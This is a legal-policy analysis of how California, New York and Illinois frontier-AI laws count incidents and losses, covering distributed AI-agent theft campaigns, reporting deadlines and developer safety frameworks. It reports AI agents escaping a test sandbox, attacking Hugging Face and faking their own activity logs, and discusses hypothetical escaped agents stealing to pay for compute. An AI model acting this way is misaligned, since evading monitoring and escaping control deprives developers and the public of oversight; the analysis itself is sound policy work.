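*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of how much current models would help an attacker without training. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 76 participants ordinary internet access and the other 77 the same access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

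Four people with the models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance. But with only nine successes in total, the trial could have missed a real effect. The data are compatible with the models group having a success rate between a quarter of the internet group's rate and 2.6 times that rate.

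Other results favoured the models slightly. Participants who had them did better on four of the five tasks and got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for routine work but often got genetic sequences and materials wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

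A developer could cite the trial under two parts of the definition. If novices do about as well with a search engine, the model's contribution may not be material, and the exclusion for publicly accessible information may apply. But the exclusion covers only information, and a model that suggests why an experiment failed from a photograph of it provides more than that. The weapons category also covers help to someone with Endo's training, whom the trial did not study. The models in the trial date from mid-2025.

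The trial measured whether people could complete the work once, and a staggered campaign would need the model's help only for that. Someone who has succeeded once has a working method and perhaps leftover material, and may need no help with later releases. The model would then contribute only to the first batch, and most of the releases, counted separately, would not directly involve it.

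## Thousands of small operations that add up

Some campaigns consist of crimes too small to attract attention individually. For example, a set of AI agents might run fake investment schemes, empty bank accounts and blackmail small businesses. If the agents committed 25,000 thefts averaging $45,000 over nine months, they would steal $1.125 billion. That is about 90 thefts a day, each equal to 0.0045 percent of the property threshold.

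The narrow reading excludes this campaign more clearly than it excludes the 300 break-ins or the five chemical releases. A judge might treat two days of continuous attacks as one event, or trace five releases to one act of help. The 25,000 thefts have different victims, dates and methods, and none depends on another. Even a theft a thousand times the average size would come to $45 million, less than 5 percent of the threshold.

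A single incident can have many victims. If one agent broke into a payment company and took $45,000 from each of 25,000 customers, the break-in would be a single incident with $1.125 billion in losses on either reading.

On the broad reading, the original campaign crosses the threshold with the 22,223rd theft, about eight months in if the thefts are evenly spaced. The state would have to connect at least that many thefts, 89 percent of the total, to one plan or controller. If it failed to trace 3,000, the rest would total only $990 million.

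### Proof of one plan or controller

How hard that is depends on how the criminals organised the work. The total is $1.125 billion in every row below.

| Who commits the thefts | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| One agent system acting on one instruction | not met: $45,000 per theft | met: $1.125 billion |
| One gang whose ten members each run their own agents | not met: $45,000 per theft | met if the members share a plan |
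| 50 crews that buy the same hacking kit from one seller | not met: $45,000 per theft | probably not met: $22.5 million per crew |
| 25,000 unconnected criminals who use the same model | not met: $45,000 per theft | not met: $45,000 per criminal |

In the first row, an operator tells a program to make money, and the program keeps copies of the model running, assigns them victims and records what they take. Those records would directly show the common controller. Because the operator does nothing after the first instruction, the campaign would probably also meet the condition of no meaningful human oversight.

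If the agent system had escaped from its developer, the state would have another argument, which could work even on the narrow reading. The control category covers a model evading control, and an evasion can last nine months, so a court could treat the escape as the incident and the thefts as harm arising from it. The developer would answer that the thefts merely happened during the escape. That answer is reasonable if the agents could have stolen just as easily without escaping, but hard to maintain if they stole to pay for the computers they ran on.

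With a gang, the state would look for shared victim lists, pooled money and orders from a leader. California's criminal law has a test for combining thefts. In *People v. Bailey* (1961), a case about a series of welfare payments obtained by fraud, the California Supreme Court held that several small takings are one grand theft if they come from "one intention, one general impulse, and one plan". The Penal Code now contains the same test. Since the AI act refers to conduct that would be "the crime" of theft, a lawyer for the state could argue that this test also applies under the act.

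A developer would cite *People v. Whitmer* (2014), in which a dealership manager sold vehicles to a series of fictitious buyers. The same court held that a thief can be guilty of a separate grand theft for each distinct taking, even when the takings are part of one scheme. So California law sometimes lets prosecutors add up small thefts, but it doesn't treat everything done under one scheme as a single act. Neither case interpreted the word "incident".

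A seller who supplies many crews is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) mentions a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. If 50 crews bought such a kit and each committed 500 thefts, the seller would know the buyers were stealing but wouldn't choose the victims or dates. A court might still find a common plan if the seller ran the payment site, took a share of every theft and could cut off a crew that broke the rules. A seller who took one payment and had no further contact with the buyers would share no plan with them beyond the sale.

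The 25,000 unconnected criminals have only the model in common, which isn't enough for the broad reading. Their crimes may still look connected, because one model tends to write similar scam messages and code for different users. A resemblance between two thefts is therefore weaker evidence that the same person was behind both. Payments into the same account or a private instruction file found in several attacks would be better evidence.

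The developer has some of this evidence, but perhaps not enough. If a gang divided its work equally among three developers' models, each developer's records would cover about 8,300 thefts and $375 million.

### Which losses count

The three acts count "tangible or intangible" property but not lost equity value. Their definitions don't mention money, ransom, stolen data or recovery costs, so any difference between the states will come from interpretation. AGORA's copy of the California act includes an instruction to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes", which would help California argue that doubtful losses count.

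Stolen money is the easiest loss to count. Theft and extortion are among the listed crimes, and victims of both usually lose money, so it would make little sense for the definition of property to exclude money. "Intangible property" comfortably covers a bank balance, although a developer might point out that California's July 2025 draft mentioned money separately and the enacted version doesn't.

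It also covers cryptocurrency. If the agents took only cryptocurrency and its price later fell by 20 percent, the campaign's total would be $1.125 billion at the prices when the thefts occurred and $900 million at the later price. The acts set no valuation date, but courts usually value stolen property as of the time of the theft, which would favour the higher figure.

The equity exclusion probably doesn't cover stolen shares. A person who has $45,000 of shares stolen has lost property, not only equity value as they would if their shares fell by $45,000 after news of a hack.

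A ransom counts toward total losses only once the victim has paid it, because the victim loses no money until then. If an insurer reimburses the victim, the loss moves to the insurer and the total stays the same.

Deleted data is a loss on any reading, but copied data is harder to classify because the owner still has it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a newspaper's confidential business information was its property, and that a reporter who leaked it to stock traders had taken away the paper's exclusive use of it. The case concerned federal fraud law, and the court didn't need to put a price on the information. A hospital's exclusive use of its patient records might have a low price, since a leak harms the patients most.

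The cost of repairing a system is an ordinary measure of property damage, but fees for investigators and lawyers are less clearly damage, because a victim may have to pay them even when nothing is broken. The federal computer-crime statute counts the cost of responding to an attack as a loss, but the AI acts have no such provision.

The next table divides the $45,000 average into four parts, with amounts invented for illustration.

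| Cost | Average per victim | Total for 25,000 victims | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money stolen or paid as ransom | $30,000 | $750 million | $750 million |
| Repair of damaged systems and data | $8,000 | $200 million | $950 million |
| Investigators, lawyers and notices to customers | $5,000 | $125 million | $1.075 billion |
| Lost sales | $2,000 | $50 million | $1.125 billion |

If a court counted only the first two, the total would be $950 million, and the campaign would fall short of the threshold even on the broad reading. Adding the cost of investigators and lawyers would take it over, as would valuing the copied data, which the table leaves at zero, at more than $2,000 per victim. A campaign of pure fraud raises few of these questions because nearly all the harm is stolen money, but an extortion campaign may raise all of them.

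### What documented campaigns have cost

Anthropic (2025) describes a data-extortion campaign by an actor it calls GTG-2002. The actor used Claude Code to steal health records, financial information and government credentials, then demanded payment without locking the victims' systems. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* reports that the campaign hit at least 17 organisations within one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

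Ransom demands sometimes exceeded $500,000. If all 17 victims had paid that amount, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1 percent of the $1 billion property threshold. Losses would have had to average about $59 million per victim to reach it.

The evidence of common control was good, since there was one actor, who had written preferred methods into a file that Claude Code used as a guide. The model still decided how to enter networks, which data to take and how to word the demands. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that one person could now do work that might once have needed a team. GTG-2002's thefts would therefore count as one incident on the broad reading, though the actor's involvement might be enough human oversight to exclude them.

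In February 2026, Amazon's threat intelligence team reported a campaign with many more targets. Between 11 January and 18 February, a Russian-speaking criminal actor used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate network firewalls, made by Fortinet, in over 55 countries. The actor got in through exposed management pages and weak passwords, and Amazon did not see the actor exploit any flaws in the devices themselves.

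Access to a firewall is usually a step towards theft or ransomware, so the number of devices is a poor measure of the damage. Losses would have had to average about $1.7 million per device to pass $1 billion. The actor also used several AI services, which shows that splitting a campaign among developers is realistic.

Anthropic's August 2025 announcement also mentions a North Korean scheme in which people use false identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies. A United Nations panel estimated in 2024 that North Korean IT workers earn between $250 million and $600 million a year. The scheme resembles the 25,000 thefts more closely than either hacking case, because it consists of many small deceptions that benefit one government over a long period. At the higher estimate, it would take in $1 billion in 20 months. But people carry out the deception, using AI as a tool, and the employers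 get some work in return, so the wages are not all a loss.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and lists scams and fraud separately from cyber operations. Any such report can include only what a company noticed. A well-run campaign of small thefts would be among the hardest to notice, so published cases are weak evidence about how large such a campaign could become.

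Figures from victims give a better idea of scale. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) collects complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). It was the first edition to separate out complaints that mention AI, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. The table combines its figures with those in Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), CyberScoop's coverage and an IC3 brochure.

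| Complaints to the FBI in 2025 | Number | Losses | Compared with $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cybercrime | 1,008,597 | $20.877 billion | 21 times |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | 8.6 times |
| Complaints that mention AI | 22,364 | more than $893 million | 89 percent |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122.5 million | 12 percent |
| Ransomware | more than 3,600 | $32.3 million | 3 percent |

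The complaints that mention AI report average losses of about $40,000, close to the $45,000 in the example. A single controller behind the 25,000 thefts would have caused greater losses than all the AI-related crime reported to the FBI in 2025. The extortion group that broke into forty companies, at a cost of $30 million each, would have caused about ten times the year's reported extortion losses.

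These figures are probably too low. Many victims never file a complaint, and the FBI warned in earlier editions of its report that ransomware losses leave out lost business, equipment and outside repair work. The AI figure is uncertain in both directions. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI said it could be too low, and the bureau confirmed AI assistance for only $632 million of the $8.6 billion in investment fraud. But a complaint that mentions AI doesn't show that the criminal used a frontier model, since a much smaller one can clone a voice or fake a photograph.

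### Reasons for the limit, and replies

California's legislators left no explanation of why they confined the definition to a single incident, but the limit has a reasonable defence.

One reason is that ordinary crime could otherwise pass the threshold every year. Investment fraud, technical-support scams, personal data breaches and business email compromise (tricking a company into sending a payment to a criminal) each cost more than $1 billion in 2025, according to IC3. Losses from all cybercrime grew 26 percent that year, and if AI-related losses grow at the same rate in 2026, they will reach about $1.125 billion. Officials would learn little about new dangers from a developer that had to report a catastrophe every year because fraudsters used its product.

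Any one company would take longer to reach $1 billion than the national total suggests, because the definition concerns one developer's models. A company whose models accounted for half of AI-related crime would pass $1 billion only when the total passed $2 billion, which would happen in 2029 at 26 percent annual growth. The conduct categories would also exclude most of these crimes, because a human scammer who uses a model to write messages is supervising it. The categories will exclude fewer crimes if criminals let agents run whole frauds alone.

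The main reply is that a common-plan test would also exclude unconnected crime. Unrelated criminals caused many of the FBI's 22,364 AI complaints, so requiring a common plan would split those losses into much smaller amounts. California's July 2025 draft included such a test in the words "scheme, or course of conduct". The worry about ordinary crime is a good reason to require some connection between thefts, but it gives little support to the narrow reading.

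Some ordinary crime does have one controller. In October 2025, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, over compounds where workers defrauded investors around the world, and sought forfeiture of bitcoin then worth about $15 billion. If the allegations are true, one organisation passed the $1 billion mark many times over by stealing from individuals. A common-plan test would not exclude such a group, but the oversight condition probably would, as long as people ran the frauds. If agents replaced the workers and the managers stopped supervising them, the act would cover the group on the broad reading, and it's hard to see why a legislature worried about autonomous AI would want to exclude it.

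A second defence is that a bounded event is easier to identify and report. California's act favours clear tests elsewhere. When the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definition of a frontier model, it must aim for simpler determinations and for definitions that outsiders can verify. An event with a date and a list of victims suits those aims. To count the 25,000 thefts together, a developer would have to keep a running total of losses it can't see, from crimes it may not be able to connect.

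The acts already allow for that difficulty to some extent. Under Illinois's reasonable-belief test, for example, the reporting deadline wouldn't start until the developer could connect the thefts. Bounded events can also be hard to recognise. A developer may find one agent system working from one account much sooner than it learns that someone used a chatbot's advice in a chemical attack.

The argument that catastrophe differs from chronic harm is the strongest of the three. A sudden disaster can overwhelm hospitals or banks before anyone responds, while a slow campaign gives people time to respond. Stopping the agents in the example after one month, when they have taken about $125 million, would prevent the other $1 billion in losses. California and Illinois send incident reports to emergency agencies, which are set up for sudden events. New York sends them to its Department of Financial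 Services, which oversees banks and insurers and is better placed to deal with long-running fraud.

But people can use that time only if they recognise the campaign. IC3 receives nearly 3,000 complaints a day, so even if all 90 daily victims complained, they would make up only about 3 percent of the total. A developer that had linked the accounts might be the first to know that one controller was behind the thefts. One purpose listed in the California act's findings is to alert policymakers and the public to "serious risks and harms" from the most advanced systems, and an alert is more useful during a campaign than after a disaster has ended.

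Under the broad reading, that alert would come late. The duty to report harm from a catastrophic risk would probably begin only when losses passed $1 billion, in the ninth month, when about $125 million in further losses could still be prevented. To get an earlier warning, a legislature would need to set a lower threshold for connected crimes or require developers to report any large campaign they discover, regardless of the losses so far.

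## What a developer must still assess and report when a campaign falls outside

None of the three acts requires a developer to report a campaign merely because it is large and has one controller. The reporting duty covers four kinds of "critical safety incident", and the single-incident test decides the result for only one of them. A developer that concludes a campaign is many incidents therefore still has to check it against the other three kinds, as does a state official reviewing that conclusion. The developer also has to work out when any deadline began and what its published framework and regular filings must contain.

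### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), that all three states define the term identically.

The list begins with unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model does. Copying or altering the weights also counts, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". One injury is enough, and it need not be serious. Suppose thieves copy a model and use it to shut down forty hospitals, injuring two patients at each. The developer has a reportable incident as soon as the first patient is hurt, however a court would count the attacks. The developer may be slow to find out, because it has no records of what a copy does on the thieves' computers.

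The next kind is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". It incorporates the whole definition of catastrophic risk, so on the narrow reading it excludes a distributed campaign.

The list then covers "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". Again, one injury is enough, and the number of attacks is irrelevant. The acts don't define loss of control, but their definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model evading its "developer or user". This suggests that an agent that ignores its user's commands could qualify even if the developer can still shut it down. But an agent that follows a criminal user's instructions is under its user's control, so the harm it causes is not reportable as a loss of control.

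The last kind, deception of the developer, requires no harm. The model must use "deceptive techniques" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Here the single-incident test applies only to possible future harm. The deception must show that some large single event has become more likely, and the developer doesn't have to count past attacks.

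| Kind of incident | Harm required | Role of the single-incident test |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or altered weights | one death or bodily injury | none |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | above the threshold, on the most natural reading | decisive for a distributed campaign |
| Loss of control | one death or bodily injury | none |
| Deception of the developer | none | part of a forecast |

The two kinds of reportable incident that don't have to meet the single-incident test require someone to be hurt, so whether a campaign that causes only financial loss is reportable depends mostly on how incidents are counted. The extortion group's forty break-ins are reportable only on the broad reading, unless the model deceived its developer. The group's lies to the developer wouldn't count, because the model must do the deceiving. If a group member told the model to disguise its work from the developer's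 monitoring, the state could argue that the model had used deceptive techniques, but it would still have to show the increased risk.

Injuries trigger a duty to report less often than the table might suggest. If the group attacks the forty hospitals with an ordinary paid account and agents that follow its orders, nobody has stolen the weights or lost control of the model. On the narrow reading, the developer would then have no duty to report even if eighty patients were seriously injured. If the same agents had escaped and attacked the hospitals by themselves, a bruise to one patient would trigger the duty.

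The legislature narrowed this part of California's bill late in the process. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 list of changes includes one limiting some categories of critical safety incident "to those that actually result in harm". Arnold and Llerena argue that requiring harm defeats the purpose of reporting, since the public would learn of a mass-casualty disaster anyway. They would make model theft and loss of control reportable even when nobody is hurt.

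### When the clock starts

| Duty | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | discovering the critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York | determining that one occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours |
| Illinois | learning facts that establish a reasonable belief that one occurred | 72 hours |
| California and Illinois, imminent danger | discovering that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |

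A developer reports to a state office under the first three rows. It must tell whichever authority is appropriate for the danger, such as the police, under the 24-hour rule.

The deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so in a campaign that crosses the threshold gradually, neither the first attack nor the one that crosses the threshold triggers them by itself. Suppose a court adopts the broad reading and the extortion group spaces its forty break-ins evenly over 90 days. Losses pass $1 billion around day 77. The developer links the accounts on day 60, but knows the losses of only 15 victims, which total $450 million. On day 100 it learns that at least 34 victims lost $30 million each, and on day 110 its investigators confirm that one group caused all of those losses.

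In Illinois the report would be due on day 103, because the developer had the facts for a reasonable belief on day 100. A developer in California might say that it discovered the incident only on day 110, which would make the report due on day 125. The Attorney General would probably respond that discovery doesn't require certainty. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that the time limit for an injury lawsuit starts when the victim suspects, or should suspect, wrongdoing. The case concerned a different kind of deadline, but its reasoning would prevent a developer from delaying a report by declining to add up losses it already knew about. If the clock started on day 100, California's deadline would be day 115. All of these dates fall after the last break-in.

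The 24-hour rule is of limited use during a campaign because it applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. In the earlier example, an attacker releases part of one batch of a chemical in a different city each month. The first release seriously injures 15 people, and the developer then learns that its model helped make the batch. More releases are likely, but the total is far below 51, and nobody has stolen the model or lost control of it. On the most natural reading, the act doesn't require the developer to call the police.

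The result would be different if harm from a catastrophic risk could be reportable while still below the threshold. The 24-hour rule modestly supports that reading, because a rule about imminent deaths makes most sense if reporting can begin before the worst harm has happened. But even without that reading, the rule has a use when an escaped model has injured one person and may injure more. Under either reading, a sensible developer would call the police.

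California may soon shorten the main deadline. A panel convened by Governor Newsom recommended cutting it from 15 days to 48 hours and requiring developers to report more types of incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In late November 2026, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

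The effect on distributed campaigns would depend on which incidents the legislature adds. In September, Newsom asked state agencies how to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Covering those incidents without requiring injury would include 25,000 thefts by escaped agents, but not the same thefts by agents following a criminal's orders.

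### The Hugging Face attack, step by step

The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was probably one incident even on the narrow reading, so we can use it to test the rest of the procedure. Only California's reporting duty was in force at the time.

Nobody reported a death or injury, so the categories for stolen weights and loss of control don't apply, even though the agents had clearly escaped their test environment. The reported harm was far below $1 billion, so on the usual reading the category for harm from a catastrophic risk doesn't apply either, which leaves only deception.

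In July, Arnold and Llerena found each part of the deception test uncertain. The agents had bypassed restrictions, but it wasn't yet public whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The evaluation was meant to measure hacking ability, so it was arguably not "designed to elicit" deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute's wording supports Arnold and Llerena's reading, because it excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. Arnold and Llerena thought the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest to meet, because the financial harm was limited and there were no injuries.

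California's Office of Emergency Services took a firmer view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson later told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". In the policy memo *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien also thought the attack probably fell below the reporting thresholds in all three states.

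OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether it filed a report under SB 53. According to KQED, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not name the Office of Emergency Services. California keeps incident reports confidential, so the lack of a public record is weak evidence that no report exists.

Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings. According to Mission Local, they found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That is a very clear case of deceiving a developer's monitoring, so the first part of the test now looks met. OpenAI also wrote that the agents' abilities "represent a critical shift in the security landscape", as CyberScoop reported. A state official could cite that statement as evidence of increased catastrophic risk.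 OpenAI could answer that the test depends on what the deception demonstrated, not on how capable the agents were.

The state's argument is slightly stronger. Agents that hide their actions while breaking into another company show that monitoring might also fail to stop a more destructive attack. A developer in OpenAI's position would be prudent to report, and the office could reasonably have changed its view after 26 August.

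If the deception was reportable, the deadline depends on when OpenAI discovered it. Covino and colleagues write that the company found evidence of the escape on 18 or 19 July. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. A 15-day deadline counted from those dates would fall between 2 and 4 August, and a 72-hour deadline would fall between 21 and 23 July. OpenAI told the public about its role on 21 July.

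The 15-day reporting period could have started earlier, but that position is harder to defend. If it started on 27 June, when staff traced suspicious activity to the evaluation, it would have ended on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. According to Axios, OpenAI has conceded that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But a signal that could have led to a discovery doesn't count as one unless a court extends the reasoning of *Jolly* to these reports.

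California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem.

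Those 80 incidents show what the SB 53 reporting duty can miss. If none of them hurt anyone or met the deception test, the act would not have required a report to the state on any of them, and it doesn't make a series of small failures reportable as a pattern. Under the Unfair Competition Law, by contrast, small violations add up, because the $2,500 penalty applies to each violation by each defendant. But if every incident counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would still be about $400,000, less than half the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

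### What the framework and regular filings must still contain

A large frontier developer must describe in its published framework how it approaches "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". Its method for counting attacks belongs in that description. The developer could write that it adds up losses from accounts it believes share a controller and reviews the case when the total reaches $250 million. The acts allow "multiple-tiered thresholds" for dangerous abilities, so a lower tier for linked attacks would fit their scheme.

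Such a promise would be legally binding because the developer must comply with its own framework. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim and said the relevant language in its framework was ambiguous (Fortune, 2026). A vague promise to consider cumulative harm would invite the same kind of dispute.

These duties have bound few companies so far. As of 26 January 2026, OpenAI was the only publicly known large frontier developer, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). Several other companies publish similar documents, but their thresholds differ from the statute's and from one another's.

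The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. These thresholds are far above the statutory ones, but the definition has no single-incident condition, so harm from a campaign could count. The framework's "High" level for hacking covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. A model that could break into forty companies at once might well reach that level, even if each company's loss were small.

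Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, the question is whether a model's help with cyberattacks would cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm is an average over possible outcomes, so many moderate attacks raise it just as one huge attack does. The framework gives no dollar figure for "severe". Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, comes closest to covering the 25,000 thefts, because widespread economic damage from scams carried out at scale is one of the outcomes Meta aims to prevent.

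All three wordings predate California's framework duty, and companies revise these documents often, but they show that developers can describe cumulative harm without much difficulty. A company that adopted the statutory definition word for word would make a weaker commitment on campaigns than the ones in these documents.

The Office of Emergency Services accepts large developers' regular summaries of internal-use risk through the same portal as incident reports, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. If OpenAI reassessed the risk from its agents after July, and if testing a model counts as using it internally, the next summary should have covered that assessment even though the office thought the attack wasn't reportable. But a company has to summarize only the assessments it has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of rule rewards companies for assessing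 less unless it also sets minimum requirements for assessments.

A campaign by customers also belongs in these documents because it shows what a released model can do, and the developer must review its framework at least once a year. If the published assessment concluded that the model could not run attacks without human help, and a campaign against forty victims shows that it can, repeating the old conclusion could breach the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The developer would then have difficulty claiming the exception for good-faith statements.

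### How the EU rule differs

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report any "serious incident". The term covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The act sets no minimum number of victims or dollar amount of damage. It presumes that a model is covered if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws.

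The extortion group's first break-in, at $30 million, could therefore be reportable as serious harm to property, without the provider waiting for the thirty-fourth. The definition covers an "incident" as well as a malfunction, which weakens any objection from the provider that the model didn't malfunction because it did what a criminal asked. The $45,000 thefts are harder to classify because each may be too small to be serious harm, and the definition doesn't specify whether to add them together.

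The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter gives a signatory two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. If similar serious incidents follow before the deadline, the company may add them to the report on the first one. It can therefore cover a fast campaign in one report without deciding whether the campaign was legally one incident.

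The same chapter requires signatories to always assess certain systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The description of cyber offence includes "attack scaling", the ability to carry out more attacks or larger ones. The forecast therefore expressly covers distributed cyber campaigns, whereas it is arguable whether the state definitions do. Fraud isn't on the list unless it involves manipulation on a large enough scale. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta declined.

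### Mistakes that leave a campaign unreported

If a developer's lawyer decides that the forty break-ins are forty incidents, that settles only one kind of critical safety incident. However the break-ins are counted, the developer could still have to file a report if the model hid its work from the developer's monitoring, or if an escaped agent injured a patient at a hospital that was broken into.

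Opening forty separate files is a related mistake, because each file might show only a customer whose agent ran for an unusually long time. Together, the files might show that no customer was giving instructions and that the agents were passing work to one another. A developer that favours the narrow reading should still investigate linked attacks as a group and leave any decision about the number of incidents until the end.

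Decisions not to report also go out of date. California and Illinois allow a developer to amend a report when it learns more, but a developer that never filed has nothing to amend, and neither act specifies when it should revisit that decision. A developer should reconsider after learning of facts like the log tampering that became known in August 2026, a first injury, a new link between accounts, or a large rise in known losses. It should also record when it learned each fact, because a dispute over a late report will depend on those dates.

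State officials also need to connect related reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, lists the triage of incident information among the design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. If the Office of Emergency Services files reports only by company and date, it could receive reports from three developers about one campaign and never connect them. Also sorting them by victim, method and suspected controller would let the office see a campaign that no single developer could see.

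## Which threat models the requirement leaves out

Every definition leaves something out, so the AI acts' omissions matter mainly if they include dangers that researchers consider central. One way to judge this is to check whether an omitted threat model (an account of who or what causes harm, how, and on what scale) appears in three places: the main international review of the evidence, the definitions of severe harm that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use, and the research literature.

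The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by more than 30 countries, has no chapter devoted to harm from many interacting agents. Its chapters on malicious use cover criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. It classes loss of control as a malfunction, and effects on jobs and human autonomy as systemic risks.

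How often a threat model recurs shows how much attention it gets, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. The three places also borrow from one another. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies, and OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's policy influenced the criteria in its own. A threat model that only academics discuss may therefore be neglected rather than minor, especially if its harm develops slowly. Companies write these policies mainly for dangers they can test for in a model.

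### How three developers define severe harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. But one of its five criteria for deciding which abilities to track most closely favours sudden harm. The outcome must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel the harm at once or that there is no feasible way to repair it, so a slow harm can meet this criterion only if it is irremediable.

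OpenAI considers the combined harm of separate crimes in one category, which covers models that survive, copy themselves and acquire resources. Its definition refers to illegal activities that "collectively" cause severe harm. This is a research category, so OpenAI studies the ability but does not yet apply the strict thresholds it uses for weapons and hacking. OpenAI began rewriting its whole safety framework in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), so these definitions may change.

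Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning and addresses the thresholds in laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. Global systems can become unstable slowly, so this definition has no single-incident condition either. One of Anthropic's thresholds requires no immediate harm and covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage making a later global catastrophe much more likely.

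Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still refers to expected harm "at severe scale". This wording applies to weapons and manipulation as well as cyberattacks, and doesn't limit the harm to one event. DeepMind notes that harm from manipulation would develop at a "lower velocity" and treats this as a reason for less costly security, whereas the acts' definition may exclude slow harm altogether. In April 2026 the company also added lower levels for some dangers, which *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, updated April 2026) describes as a way to notice less extreme risks sooner.

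The phrase "arising from a single incident" appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. The phrase follows the word "including", so it describes one kind of severe harm without excluding others. This example mentions 50 fatalities but not serious injuries, which makes it narrower than SB 53's definition. OpenAI also warns in the document that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

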